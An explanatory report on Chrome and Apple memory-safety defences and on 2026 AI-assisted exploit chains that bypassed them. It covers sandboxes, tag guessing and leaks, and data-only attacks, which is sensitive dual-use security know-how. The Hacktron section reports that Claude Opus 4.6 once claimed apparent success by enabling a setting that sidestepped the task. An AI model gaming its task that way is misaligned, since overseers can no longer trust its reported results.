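MiraclePtr deals with use-after-free bugs by counting pointers. Developers declare pointers inside objects as a special type, `raw_ptr`. When a `raw_ptr` starts pointing to a piece of memory, Chrome adds one to a counter stored with that memory, and it subtracts one when the pointer goes away. If the program frees the memory while the counter is above zero, PartitionAlloc overwrites the memory with a fixed pattern and quarantines it.

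In the earlier example of a browser tab, MiraclePtr would keep text from a web page out of the freed slot. The browser would follow its old pointer, read the fixed pattern and probably crash. The bug would still be there, but an attacker could no longer control what the program reads.

MiraclePtr protects only pointers that developers have wrapped. It misses pointers in local variables and in any fields that developers have excluded, for instance because reference counting would slow down important code. It also doesn't prevent spatial bugs or protect objects in V8's heap. Google enabled MiraclePtr outside the renderer in Chrome 118, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, and Esage lists Android's renderer as the remaining exception in Chrome 148.

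Esage found one promising bug by reading the source code, but then found during testing that MiraclePtr protected against it. Google had built the protection into some common Chromium code patterns, so it wasn't visible in the code where the bug occurred. Esage looked for a way around it, found none in the time available and did not bother to report the bug. Other bugs on the list remained exploitable because they involved pointers that MiraclePtr didn't cover.

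Google's bounties give some idea of its confidence in the design. It offers up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain and up to $250,128 more if the chain exploits memory protected by MiraclePtr, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. Google therefore values a bypass of this one defence about as highly as the rest of the chain.

### The process sandbox

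An attacker who escapes V8's heap sandbox can take over the renderer, but the operating system lets the renderer do very little. On Windows, the renderer has restricted access to files and other objects, and it can't call the part of the kernel that manages windows. On Linux and Android, a filter limits the system calls it can make.

To get further, an attacker needs a bug in the kernel or in a more privileged part of Chrome. They might first move into the GPU process, which handles graphics. This process has its own sandbox, but Chrome has to leave it fairly open because graphics drivers need broad access to the system.

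An attacker also has to defeat ASLR again in each new process. This requires a leak in the same process as the bug they want to exploit, and Esage found that bugs that simply disclose memory are rare in Chrome. The renderer and browser processes are so different that looking for a leak in each amounts to two specialist projects. Esage thinks this is why most real attackers have escaped the sandbox through the operating system's kernel or a logic bug, or settled for what they could do inside the renderer.

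Esage considers older defences such as ASLR mostly friction, because an attacker can often get past them with the same bug and some luck. MiraclePtr and the newer allocator defences are closer to hard barriers, because an attacker whose bug they block usually has to find a different one. However, a few weeks of work by one researcher can't show what share of bugs they stop.

Esage expects attackers to get around the newest defences by looking for code the defences don't cover, platforms where they are weaker and flaws in how they work. Two teams that used AI to attack Chrome in 2026 found such openings.

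### Five bugs in three months

In *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security company Calif describes using AI to build a five-bug exploit chain from a web page to Chrome's GPU process.

| Process | Source of the bug | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | V8's Maglev compiler | control inside the heap sandbox |
| Renderer | a legacy V8 string feature | leaked information needed for the escape |
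| Renderer | V8's JavaScript Promise Integration | an escape from the heap sandbox and code execution |
| GPU | a memory leak | leaked memory contents, used to defeat ASLR |
| GPU | a memory-corruption bug | reading, writing and control of the process |

Two of the five bugs only leaked information, one in each process. This fits Esage's point that attackers have to bypass ASLR separately each time.

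The Maglev bug led to a use-after-free in V8's own heap, which PartitionAlloc and MiraclePtr don't cover, so they could not have stopped it. V8's garbage collector frees JavaScript objects when nothing refers to them. Maglev wrongly skipped a step that records certain references for the collector, so the collector freed an object that was still in use.

Calif found the first bug, in the GPU process, in early March 2026. It found the V8 bugs about a month later and had working exploits for them within two weeks. It demonstrated the chain on Windows in early May, then spent a couple more weeks on and off making it work almost every time. Three people did the work part-time. Quang Luong, who found all the bugs, had almost no background in browser research. Calif estimates that a leading offensive security firm would previously have needed six months to a year of full-time work.

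AI helped most with the slow, repetitive parts of exploit development. Exploits that reuse freed memory often depend on arranging other objects around it precisely, and small changes can make them fail. Claude and OpenAI's Codex worked out these arrangements with little guidance. The researchers specified how reliable the result should be and tested it themselves.

Claude also supplied mathematics that the team didn't know. The leak in the GPU process returned memory as pixel coordinates, and the researchers could not work out how to recover the original bytes. Claude suggested Sterbenz's lemma, which gives conditions under which a computer can subtract one floating-point number from another without a rounding error. This let the team recover every byte exactly.

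People were still important in finding the bugs. The team chose what information to give the models, asked for a shortlist of exploitable bugs and discussed each candidate with the model before accepting or rejecting it. It did not let agents search Chrome's source code on their own. Calif considers the choice of information decisive, especially for the GPU bugs it found with Google's Gemini.

Claude also needed human help when the team moved the exploit from V8's test program to Chrome. It tried many strategies on its own but missed the necessary idea. When a researcher gave it a hint of a few words, it solved the problem immediately.

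Google paid $117,000 in bounties for the work. The chain did not give an attacker control of the whole computer, because the GPU process is restricted. An attacker would have needed at least one more bug to escape those restrictions.

### Three bugs in six days

In August, XBOW, another security company, went further with a chain that escaped both of Chrome's sandboxes and ran code on Windows when someone opened a web page (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026, *Zero to Calc in Six Days*). The chain needed three bugs, cost about $40,000 in model fees, and earned Google's full $250,000 reward. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

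The first bug was in Maglev again, and the heap sandbox contained it. The second was outside V8, in the code that displays animated WebP images. That code relied on data inside the 4-gigabyte region staying consistent, which the heap sandbox was never designed to guarantee. The mistake let the attacker write once to a chosen address outside the region.

The third bug was in Crashpad, the program that collects information when part of Chrome crashes. Crashpad runs without a sandbox, so the attacker could skip the GPU and browser processes. The bug was an overflow, a type of error MiraclePtr does not address.

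The six days followed months of preparation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and took two months to build its first full Chrome chain. The six days therefore show how quickly an experienced team with its tools ready can build another. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that, before language models, four people would have needed six to nine months. Nobody has repeated Calif's or XBOW's project without AI, so the time saved is the teams' own estimate.

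XBOW split the job among AI agents. Some searched for new bugs while others worked on V8, the two escapes or joining the stages. The agents tested ideas and wrote the first versions of the exploits. People chose the targets, questioned the results and decided which pieces to use.

The researchers also built each stage so that they could replace it without redoing the others. The Hacker News says Google already knew about one of the bugs, but XBOW swapped in a backup and the chain still worked. Apple argues that breaking one step often ruins an attacker's whole plan. That is less true when the attacker has backups, which AI makes easier to produce.

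A more capable model has since built another Chrome chain. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described how an unreleased research model built a one-click attack that ran code on the victim's computer. *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), from the Japanese technology site TECH+, reports that the attack combined four bugs and ran its code outside the sandbox.

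### An old Chrome engine inside Discord

Hacktron ran a much cheaper experiment shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It targeted Discord, a chat program built with Electron, which lets developers write desktop programs as web pages. Each Electron program has its own copy of Chromium, which its developer has to keep up to date. Discord's copy was version 138, nine major versions behind Chrome.

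Its main window also had no process sandbox, so an attacker only had to gain control inside V8's heap and escape the heap sandbox. Hacktron did both with bugs that Google had already fixed. The V8 bug affected versions up to Chrome 146. The sandbox escape came from a public report in Chromium's bug tracker, which V8's developers had closed in autumn 2025.

Claude Opus 4.6 did almost all the work, which took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of help from a researcher. The model tried 27 approaches that failed before it found one that worked. It could not exploit one bug that the researcher knew how to exploit, and it did not recognise that another was easier to exploit, so the researcher eventually picked the bugs.

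The researcher spent the 20 hours noticing when the model was repeating itself without making progress, ending hopeless sessions and suggesting better directions, but never used the debugger or explained how V8 works. Opus 4.6 often guessed how memory was arranged instead of checking, and in long sessions it forgot what it had already tried. One apparent success came from turning on a setting that lets web pages start other programs, which avoided the task.

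The same model exploited almost no V8 bugs when working alone in ExploitGym, even with the defences off. Hacktron's result suggests that such tests can underestimate what a model can do for a patient user with some security knowledge.

The experiment provides little evidence about current Chrome, because an up-to-date copy has neither bug and would also confine the renderer in a process sandbox. Even against Discord, an attacker would need a separate flaw in its website to get the exploit onto the page.

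The results matter more for the many other programs that bundle Chromium. When Chrome was at version 147, Hacktron found version 132 in Slack, 142 in the code editor Cursor, 144 in Notion and 146 in Anthropic's own Claude Desktop. These programs had the process sandbox switched on, so an attacker would need a third bug, but public records already listed suitable bugs that remained unfixed in these programs. The researcher was about 60% confident that a few thousand dollars and enough supervision would suffice to take over Claude Desktop.

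As with Firefox, attackers can use each Chromium fix to learn where to look in programs that still lack it. Public reports of sandbox bypasses help researchers strengthen current Chrome, but attackers can also follow them to exploit an old copy.

### What each layer cost the attackers

| | Calif | XBOW (Dolan-Gavitt) | Hacktron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chrome | Chrome | Chrome 138, as bundled with Discord |
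| Bugs | 5 new | 3 new | 2 already fixed |
| Where the attack ended | GPU process, still restricted | outside all sandboxes | outside the heap sandbox, with no process sandbox to escape |
| Time | 3 months | 6 days, after months of preparation | 1 week |
| Human work | 3 people, part-time | mainly 1 researcher, with colleagues | about 20 hours |
| Money | $117,000 in bounties | about $40,000 in fees, $250,000 bounty | $2,283 in fees |

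Every team needed a second bug to get past the heap sandbox, and Calif needed a third to supply the leak. Without the heap sandbox, one strong V8 bug might have been enough to take over the renderer in all three cases. Calif needed two more bugs to get past the process sandbox, and XBOW needed one. Discord had switched off the process sandbox in its main window, so Hacktron could skip the most difficult remaining step.

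PartitionAlloc and MiraclePtr are harder to judge from these cases because they mostly stop bugs from becoming usable, and the bugs they block never appear in a finished chain. The bugs Esage abandoned are therefore better evidence that these defences work than any successful exploit. In the cost model, the sandboxes add links to the chain, while these two defences reduce *q*, the share of candidate bugs that survive.

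However, adding layers does not guarantee that attackers will need a longer chain. XBOW got further than Calif with two fewer bugs because one of its bugs was in a program that ran outside the sandbox. Moving that program into a sandbox, or rewriting it in a memory-safe language, might protect Chrome more than strengthening a layer that attackers can already bypass.

XBOW paid about $13,000 in model fees per bug in its final chain, compared with about $1,100 for Hacktron. Hacktron's figure is close to the $1,400 that Mythos Preview cost per successful exploit on ExploitBench, which also used known bugs. XBOW had to find new bugs, cross an extra sandbox and prepare backups, so its fees are a better guide to the cost of a current Chrome chain. They are still low compared with the salaries of four specialists for six to nine months. For an experienced team attacking Chrome on Windows, AI seems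 to have lowered the cost of a chain faster than recent hardening has raised it.

### Bounty prices since the spring

Google's bounties also suggest that single bugs have become easier to find. After Google revised the programme in August 2024, basic reports of memory corruption earned $25,000, $10,000 or $7,000, according to SecurityWeek. In spring 2026 it cut the base reward for a memory-safety bug to $500, with higher payments for bugs that were easier to reach or exploit. It also ended bonuses for showing that a bug could read and write memory or run code, because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

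The reward for a full chain stayed at up to $250,000. Google said it wanted to spend more on types of bug that were still difficult for AI tools, TechRadar reports. Google expected its total bounty payments for 2026 to exceed the previous year's record of $17.1 million, despite lower rewards for individual Chrome bugs, according to SecurityWeek.

These prices are only a rough guide to how hard bugs are to find. Google sets them itself, and someone has to check every report, including the useless ones, so many bad reports could push prices down even if good bugs were no easier to find.

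On 13 October Google partially reversed its cuts to Chrome bug rewards (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). It raised the base reward for memory corruption from $500 to $2,000. Controlled reads and crashes in the browser, GPU and network processes now earn $4,000, and high-impact bugs can earn up to $20,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). The new base reward is still less than a third of the lowest 2024 figure.

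XBOW's chain was the first to earn the full $250,000 under the 2026 rules. Google will pay that amount at most four times a year, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026), so bounty payments may become a poor measure of how many chains exist if more teams can build them in days.

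## Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement: how memory tagging works and how Apple tested it

With memory tagging, the processor makes the kind of check that MiraclePtr makes in Chrome. It checks every read and write of tagged memory, regardless of who wrote the code. Arm, whose processor architecture is used in almost every phone, published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple spent about five years turning it into a defence against spyware called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which arrived with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025.

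### Tags on memory and pointers

MTE divides memory into 16-byte granules and gives each one a four-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. Storing the tags takes about 3% extra memory. Every 64-bit pointer also carries a tag, in top bits that the processor doesn't need to find an address.

When a program allocates memory, the allocator selects a tag, writes it to every granule of the new object and puts the same tag in the pointer it returns. The pointer keeps its tag when the program copies it or moves it along the object. At each read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the granule's. In *Adopt Memory Integrity Enforcement and Pointer Authentication*, a talk for app developers, Apple engineers Perla, Bigarella and Hunt (2026) describe the two tags as a key and a lock. The comparison is part of the processor's ordinary load and store instructions, so most programs need no changes.

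MTE can report a mismatch in two main ways. In synchronous mode, the processor stops the program before the bad access takes effect. In asynchronous mode, it lets the access through and sets a flag, which the operating system usually checks when the program next makes a system call. Asynchronous mode is generally faster, but it gives an attacker time to act before the flag is checked. Brand (2023), a researcher at Project Zero, demonstrated ways to exploit this delay and expected that a malicious web page could usually finish its attack without making a system call.

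Some processors also offer a compromise in which reads are checked synchronously and writes asynchronously. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as less than ideal for security, because attackers generally corrupt memory by writing to it.

### An overflow and a use-after-free

The chat program described earlier copies a 24-byte name into a 16-byte buffer. Suppose the allocator has given the buffer tag 5 and the next object tag 9. The processor allows the first 16 bytes to be written because the pointer and the buffer both have tag 5. The seventeenth byte would land in the next granule, whose tag doesn't match the pointer's. In synchronous mode, the processor stops the program before the neighbouring object changes.

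If the program had requested 20 bytes instead, the allocator would have used two granules, or 32 bytes. A 24-byte name would then overflow the buffer but stay within the second granule, so the tags would match. This does little harm because the extra bytes fall into unused padding. The gap is more serious when the buffer and the function's address are fields of the same object. The allocator receives one request for the whole object and gives it one tag, so the processor allows an overflow from one field into the other.

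In the use-after-free example, two parts of a browser have pointers to the same tab object. The object and both pointers have tag 3. When the user closes the tab, the allocator changes the memory's tag to 12, but one part of the browser still has its old pointer, with tag 3. If the browser uses that pointer after the memory has been reused for text from a web page, the tags don't match and the browser crashes. Unlike MiraclePtr, tagging lets the allocator reuse the memory immediately, without having to track the old pointer.

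### The odds of guessing a tag

If the allocator picks tags at random and all 16 are equally likely, an invalid pointer still matches the memory's tag 1 time in 16. An exploit that needs two independent matches gets both 1 time in 256. If the program restarts after each crash and chooses new tags, an attacker can keep trying. For an exploit that needs only one match, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%.

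| Matches the exploit needs | Success on one attempt | Success within 20 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 72% | 47 |
| 2 | 0.39% | 7.5% | 766 |
| 3 | 0.024% | 0.5% | about 12,300 |

Brand assumed that a sophisticated attacker wants an exploit to work about 95% of the time. If the exploit depends on a single blind guess, the attacker would have to be prepared to crash the target 46 times to reach that rate.

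Avraham and Ke (2026), in *MTE as a microscope*, use the calculation in the last row to explain why tagging is so effective against full chains. The calculation applies only if every step needs a fresh guess. An attacker whose first guess succeeds may be able to read memory, including pointers with their tags, and so not have to guess again. The whole chain would then succeed about as often as its first step.

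An allocator can also choose tags that catch more errors than purely random ones would. Brand pointed out that giving alternate objects odd and even tags could stop any overflow from one object straight into the next. Apple uses a different rule with the same effect. According to Apple's *xzone malloc*, the documentation for the allocator that iPhone apps and services use, the allocator picks a random tag but excludes the tags of neighbouring blocks and the block's own previous tag. At the edge of a memory page, it does not yet exclude neighbours' tags.

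An overflow into the next object on the same page therefore fails every time. A stale pointer also fails when something new first fills the slot. Each later round of freeing and refilling has about a 1 in 13 chance of restoring the original tag, assuming three tags are excluded and the rest are equally likely. Apple's tagging thus reliably blocks some uses of a bug, but whether it blocks others, such as a write that skips the neighbouring object to reach one farther away, depends on chance.

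### What a wrong guess costs the attacker

Guessing a tag takes almost no work, but a wrong guess causes a crash, which can alert the victim and produces a report that may lead the developer to the bug. Noh and colleagues argue that this could damage the spyware business in particular. A company that has paid millions of dollars for an exploit needs to use it against many people to recover the money, and each failed attempt could end the exploit's useful life early.

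This makes tagging harder for AI to overcome than defenses that only slow attackers down. A model can shorten the weeks of work needed to prepare an exploit, but it can't improve the odds of a blind guess at a tag or stop a crash report from reaching Apple. In the cost model, a wrong guess can leave the attacker with one fewer usable bug.

Avraham and Ke, who work for the device-management company Jamf, describe a crash log from an iPhone 17 Pro running iOS 26.4. The phone crashed because of a use-after-free in the kernel's networking code. One thread looked up an object and then had to wait, and another thread freed the object in the meantime. The log showed the pointer's old tag, the memory's new tag and the exact instruction that tried to use the freed object. It also showed that the first thread had been waiting for a lock, which helped the researchers work out the order of events.

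Nobody was attacking the phone. On an older iPhone, the same bug would have left no trace, because the allocator fills freed memory with zeros and the kernel happened to accept a zero and continue running. The case is independent evidence that MIE catches real bugs on phones in ordinary use, but it doesn't test how well MIE works against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

Crashes won't deter every attacker. Brand notes that in some situations even a very unreliable exploit can be used without much extra risk of detection. A kernel crash is harder to hide because it restarts the whole phone.

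### How attackers can learn the tags

An attacker may be able to learn the right tag instead of guessing it by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can slightly change how long later operations take. A tag mismatch during this work doesn't crash the program, so if the mismatch also affects the timing, an attacker can test all 16 tags without anyone noticing.

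Project Zero had looked for a leak of this kind in early MTE hardware and found none. Kim, Lee and colleagues then found two on Google's Pixel 8, the first phone to support MTE (*TikTag*, 2024). They could learn a tag in under four seconds with a success rate above 95%, and they used the leaks to bypass MTE-based defences in Chrome and the Linux kernel. VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, independently found a leak related to one of these.

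The companies involved disagreed about how much this mattered. Arm said that random tags were "not designed to be a full solution against an interactive adversary", as SecurityWeek reported, and that it did not expect tags to stay secret from software running in the same memory space. Chrome's security team decided not to fix the problem. V8's heap sandbox was never meant to keep memory contents secret, and Chrome did not use MTE by default at the time. Android's team accepted the finding as a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8 and paid the researchers a bounty.

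VUSec's own response was StickyTags, a system that doesn't rely on keeping tags secret. It assigns tags in a fixed rotation according to an object's position in memory, so an attacker who knows every tag still can't overflow into the next object. The tradeoff is that StickyTags doesn't protect against use-after-free bugs, because each memory slot keeps its tag when a new object occupies it and a stale pointer still matches.

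How easily an attacker can learn the tags depends on where the attack starts. Brand considered tag leaks certain in a browser, where the attacker supplies JavaScript and can time how it runs. For an attacker who can only send a file to a messaging app, he considered them "likely impossible in most cases". Many zero-click spyware attacks start with such a file, so tagging should be strongest at the first step of those chains. Once attackers control the app, they can run their own code on the phone and look for leaks, so keeping the tags secret matters most when they go on to attack the kernel.

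### What Apple added to MTE

Apple concluded that the original MTE was not good enough as a defence. It rejected asynchronous mode because of the delay between a bad access and its detection. It also objected that MTE did not check access to untagged memory, such as the global variables that hold many of a program's settings. An attacker could use an out-of-bounds bug in a tagged object to reach those variables without being checked.

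Apple worked with Arm on a revised specification, Enhanced MTE, which Arm released in 2022. It closes the second gap by requiring an attacker who reaches untagged memory from a tagged region to know that region's tag. MIE uses Enhanced MTE only in synchronous mode and combines it with Apple's hardened allocators and measures to keep the tags secret.

Perla and colleagues explain their allocator design in terms of an "aggressor", the memory that a bug lets an attacker misuse, and a "victim", the memory the attacker wants to change. To build a reliable exploit, an attacker has to predict and control the distance between the two. The distance is one position in an overflow into a neighbour and zero in a use-after-free, because the victim then occupies the aggressor's old slot.

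Apple's allocators make that distance hard to control by sorting objects into buckets by type. The compiler works out the type of object needed at each place where the program requests memory, and passes this information to the allocator. In apps and services, the allocator has one bucket for data that contains no pointers, another for objects written in Apple's Objective-C language, and between one and four for everything else. Each bucket keeps its own range of addresses for as long as the program runs, so memory that held an object from one bucket can't normally be reused for an object from another.

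The allocator sorts types into the general buckets at random and keeps the result until the device restarts, so an attacker can't get a better arrangement by repeatedly crashing the program. With four buckets and an even spread, any two types would share a bucket on about a quarter of phones, and an exploit that depends on a particular pair sharing a bucket would fail on the rest. Unlike guessing a tag, this may require the attacker to adapt the exploit to each phone.

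A large program has thousands of types, so many share each of the four buckets, and an attacker can use one object to reach another in the same bucket. Apple uses tags to close this gap. Its allocator tags most blocks of up to 32 kilobytes. It gives blocks of up to 4 kilobytes a new tag as soon as the program frees them, so the processor is very likely to catch any later use of an old pointer. It gives larger blocks a new tag only when the program reuses them, which is faster. Until then, an attacker with an old pointer can still read and write the freed block, but can't use that pointer to reach the next object stored there.

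Using tags only where the allocators fall short also reduces the number of checks. Noh and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 2% on Apple's M5 laptop chip. In *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive*, the security training company 8kSec reports finding 12 places in the compiled iPhone kernel that call the routine for setting tags, including the main allocator and the networking code. This is some outside confirmation that Apple has applied tagging widely.

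Apple calls its measures against tag leaks Tag Confidentiality Enforcement. The Secure Page Table Monitor, which has more privileges than the kernel, protects the stored tags and the kernel allocator's records even after an attacker has taken over the kernel. When the kernel reads or writes memory for an app, its accesses must pass the same tag checks as the app's own. Otherwise an attacker could use the kernel to make an access that the processor would have blocked from the app.

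Apple also addressed ways that speculative execution could undermine the tags. In response to TikTag and StickyTags, it designed its chips so that tag values don't influence speculation. It also regularly reseeds the random number generator that chooses tags, so that an attacker can't predict the next one.

The third problem was Spectre variant 1, a weakness from 2018 in which an attacker misleads the processor's predictions to make it leak data. Full protection slows programs too much for consumer devices. Apple instead restricts which types of data each leak can reach. It estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to exploit a bug more than 95% of the time, unless one of those pieces is connected with the bug itself. AI models are good at long searches like this, so this part of MIE looks more likely than the redesigned tag check to slow attackers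 rather than stop them.

### Apple's attempts to break MIE

Apple's offensive research team, which attacks the company's own products, worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025. It began with theoretical attacks, then ran attacks in simulation and finally on prototypes of the new hardware. When an attack strategy worked, Apple changed the design to block it.

In its published evaluation, Apple tried to rebuild exploit chains from spyware attacks on iPhones over the previous three years. It shows six of the chains step by step and marks where the allocators, the tagging or both stop the attack. The attackers would have run into MIE early, while they still had little control over the phone. Brand had identified this as the main advantage of tagging in general. Tagging can detect the first dangerous access, whereas defences such as control-flow integrity act only after the attacker has corrupted memory.

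The team then tried swapping in other bugs. When a security update fixes one memory-safety bug, an attacker can usually substitute another and keep the rest of the chain. According to Apple, this didn't work against MIE because it blocked so many steps that no substitute could restore the chain. Some forms of memory corruption remained possible, but they were unreliable and too limited for an attacker to build on.

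Old exploit chains are a fairly easy test for a new defence, because the people who wrote them had no reason to plan for MIE. Apple acknowledged this and also tested recent bugs that it thought were most likely to survive MIE. For each bug, the team listed every method of exploitation it could find.

Apple had tested its kernel allocator in a similar way against SockPuppet, a use-after-free bug from 2019. It chose that bug because so much about it favoured the attacker. A hard case like this makes a test more convincing, since a defence that stops the strongest bugs should also stop weaker ones of the same kind.

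Apple doesn't say how many recent bugs it tried or how long it spent on each, so its results don't provide a survival rate for the cost model. The six chains are too few to estimate one. Even if each had a 39% chance of surviving MIE, independently of the others, all six would fail about 5% of the time. Chains from the same few spyware companies probably share techniques, which makes the sample even less informative.

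The team had source code, prototype chips and access to the designers, which no spyware company has, so its failure is stronger evidence than a failure by outsiders would be. But the designers had already used the team's ideas to improve MIE, so by the end the team was testing the system against ideas that had shaped it. An outsider might try something else. Apple also had an interest in publishing a good result.

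Apple tested Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) mostly before AI models could build serious exploits, so models may succeed where human attackers failed. In 2026 Calif built the first public kernel memory-corruption exploit for an M5 with MIE switched on, according to *Calif MIE, Part I*.

Apple's evaluation supports the narrower conclusion that MIE makes old spyware chains useless on new iPhones and forces attackers to replace much more than a single bug. This makes attacks harder, but the published results can't show how much harder or for how long.

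### What MIE does not cover

MIE can't stop a logic flaw, in which the program does the wrong thing while accessing only memory it is allowed to use. It also doesn't prevent an overflow from one field to another within the same object. Apple describes such bugs as extremely rare and says even fewer could support a full attack. Avraham and Ke add that a program can still mistake one type of object for another within the same group.

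A less obvious gap is that Apple's allocator for apps and services doesn't tag data without pointers by default. If the chat program ran on an iPhone 17 and stored each name in its own buffer, the processor would not stop the long name from overflowing. The allocator would still keep the name away from function addresses, so the overflow would reach only other data without pointers. This makes it hard to take over the program's code, but a data-only attack might still be possible if that data included something important, such as a user's permissions. Developers can choose to tag this data as well.

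Programs that manage their own memory can lose the protection without their developers realising. Some keep a pool of used objects and reuse them without going through Apple's allocator. The memory then keeps its old tag, so a stale pointer still works. Others, such as the Dolby decoder, request one large block and divide it up themselves, so an overflow from one part into another stays within a single allocation. Perla and colleagues urge developers to use the system allocator wherever possible. Since version 26.1 of its operating systems, Apple has also provided tools for adding tags to a custom allocator.

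By default, MIE protects the kernel and more than 70 of Apple's own processes. Other companies have to turn it on for their apps, including the messaging and social media apps that spyware often targets. Apple's *Enabling enhanced security for your app* warns developers that the checks can slow an app down or make it crash. When a developer turns on tagging, Apple's tools also turn on a "soft mode" that reports tag mismatches without stopping the app. The tags don't protect users until the developer turns soft mode off.

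Tagging also needs new hardware. Apple's *Operating system integrity* lists the A19 and M5 as the first chips that support MIE. Older iPhones benefit from the type-separating allocators, which Apple introduced for the kernel in iOS 15 and for other software in iOS 17. But they have no tags to protect objects within a bucket, and most iPhones in use will lack tagging for years.

New iPhones can help protect older ones, because a crash on an iPhone 17 may reveal a bug that Apple can then fix on every model. Attackers can learn from the same crashes. The networking bug that Avraham and Ke found reliably caused a crash on the new hardware. On an older iPhone it had no visible effect, though they considered it exploitable.

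## The 2026 exploits against Apple's memory tagging

Calif, the company behind the five-bug Chrome chain, built the first public exploit to survive MIE on a Mac in spring 2026, about eight months after Apple released the system. The Mac had an M5 chip. By November, Calif had also demonstrated attacks on the iPhone 18 Pro, including one against a phone in Apple's strictest security mode.

### From two bugs to root on an M5 Mac

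Bruce Dang, a researcher at Calif, found the two kernel bugs on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit for macOS 26.4.1. The exploit is a data-only attack that chains the two bugs to give a program run by an ordinary user root access, which means full control of the machine. It worked on a physical M5 Mac with MIE protecting the kernel.

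Calif says it found the route into macOS by accident. The team had already been exploring how AI could help build exploits that work under memory tagging, so the few days in April don't include everything it had learned beforehand. The six days for XBOW's Chrome chain also leave out earlier learning.

In May the team took a printed report to Apple's headquarters, hoping to avoid the volume of submissions that had overwhelmed some entrants to a recent hacking contest. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described the bugs on 27 July, after Apple had fixed them in macOS 26.6. The exploit took about five days to build and could have worked for up to 12 weeks before the fix.

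Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find both bugs and assisted throughout exploit development. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belong to known classes, and that once it has learned to attack a class of problem, it can handle nearly any example. MIE was too new for this to apply, and Calif says that bypassing it without human help "can be tricky" and that its experts helped with this part. Calif hasn't said which steps the experts had to solve themselves, so the case shows what a strong model and specialists can do together but not how much each contributed.

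Calif's work took three people five to seven days, or 15 to 21 person-days. Project Zero spent three weeks on a basic proof of concept for its Pixel 9 driver bug, with kernel ASLR ineffective and memory tagging switched off. The two jobs differ in many ways, but Calif seems to have spent similar effort on a much better-defended kernel. On this rough comparison, AI offset much of the extra work Apple's hardening was supposed to create.

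The exploit requires an attacker who can already run a program on the Mac, so it would not have allowed a remote takeover. It also targeted a Mac rather than an iPhone, where an attacker who has taken over an app still has to reach the faulty kernel code from inside the app's sandbox.

### How a data-only attack can survive tagging

Tagging is best at catching overflows and use-after-free bugs, but neither of Calif's bugs begins that way.

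One of them leaks uninitialised memory. The kernel sets aside a buffer, fails to fill it and copies its contents to the user's program. Each read stays inside a buffer the kernel is allowed to use, so the tags match. The program receives whatever earlier code left there, which may include kernel addresses. If one of those addresses came from a tagged pointer, the program also receives its tag.

The other is a type confusion, in which the kernel treats an object of one type as another. If the first type holds an ordinary number where the second holds a pointer, the kernel uses the number as an address. The processor still checks the tag, but the tag is part of the number, so an attacker who controls the number and has learned a suitable address from a leak may not need to guess the tag.

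Apple's allocators also help less against this kind of bug, because an attacker who can supply an address directly has less need to control how objects are arranged in memory.

The attacker still has to turn access to kernel memory into control of the machine. Apple's processors cryptographically sign many important pointers, a defence called pointer authentication, so a forged pointer usually fails when the kernel tries to use it. A data-only attack can avoid changing those pointers, and if it writes through a valid address with the right tag, there is no tag mismatch for the processor to detect.

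This explains in general how such bugs can work together. Calif saved the details of its own exploit for a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and a 55-page report to follow. In mid-November, the full report was not among the ten pieces of Apple research listed on Calif's website (Calif, 2026).

Blazakis and colleagues describe MIE as a mesh of overlapping filters that blocks many classes of bug. The share of bugs that survive MIE, *q* in the cost model, should therefore vary widely by class. It may be close to zero for a simple overflow into the next object but much higher for a type confusion that gives an attacker control of an address. An AI model that can search for a given class of bug lets attackers focus on the classes where *q* is highest.

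### Kimi K3 attempts the same exploit

Calif turned the two bugs into a public challenge. Entrants had to start from an ordinary account and use both bugs to gain root on a modern Mac with full MIE. People, AI models and mixed teams could enter. Calif called the challenge deliberately artificial, because these bugs aren't necessarily the easiest way to get root on a Mac.

Matt Suiche, a security researcher, gave it to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agent was active for 43 hours, nearly all of them in the five days up to 5 August, and used an estimated 8.8 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Suiche left the technical decisions to the agent and reviewed its work, telling it when it had reached a dead end or needed to think harder. The agent also wrote the account of the attempt, *Calif MIE, Part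 I*.

Kimi K3 had Calif's description of the bugs, so it didn't need to find them. It built primitives for reading and writing kernel memory and checked the write primitive in three independent ways. It also worked out the kernel's random address after nine separate restarts. It twice changed a kernel setting that controls checks on which code may run, but none of these steps gave it root access.

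Two of Apple's defences blocked the most direct routes. The system keeps the records of users' privileges in memory that ordinary kernel code can't change, and pointer authentication protected the pointers that would have been most useful for the agent to replace. Calif reached root with the same pair of bugs, so these defences did not block every route.

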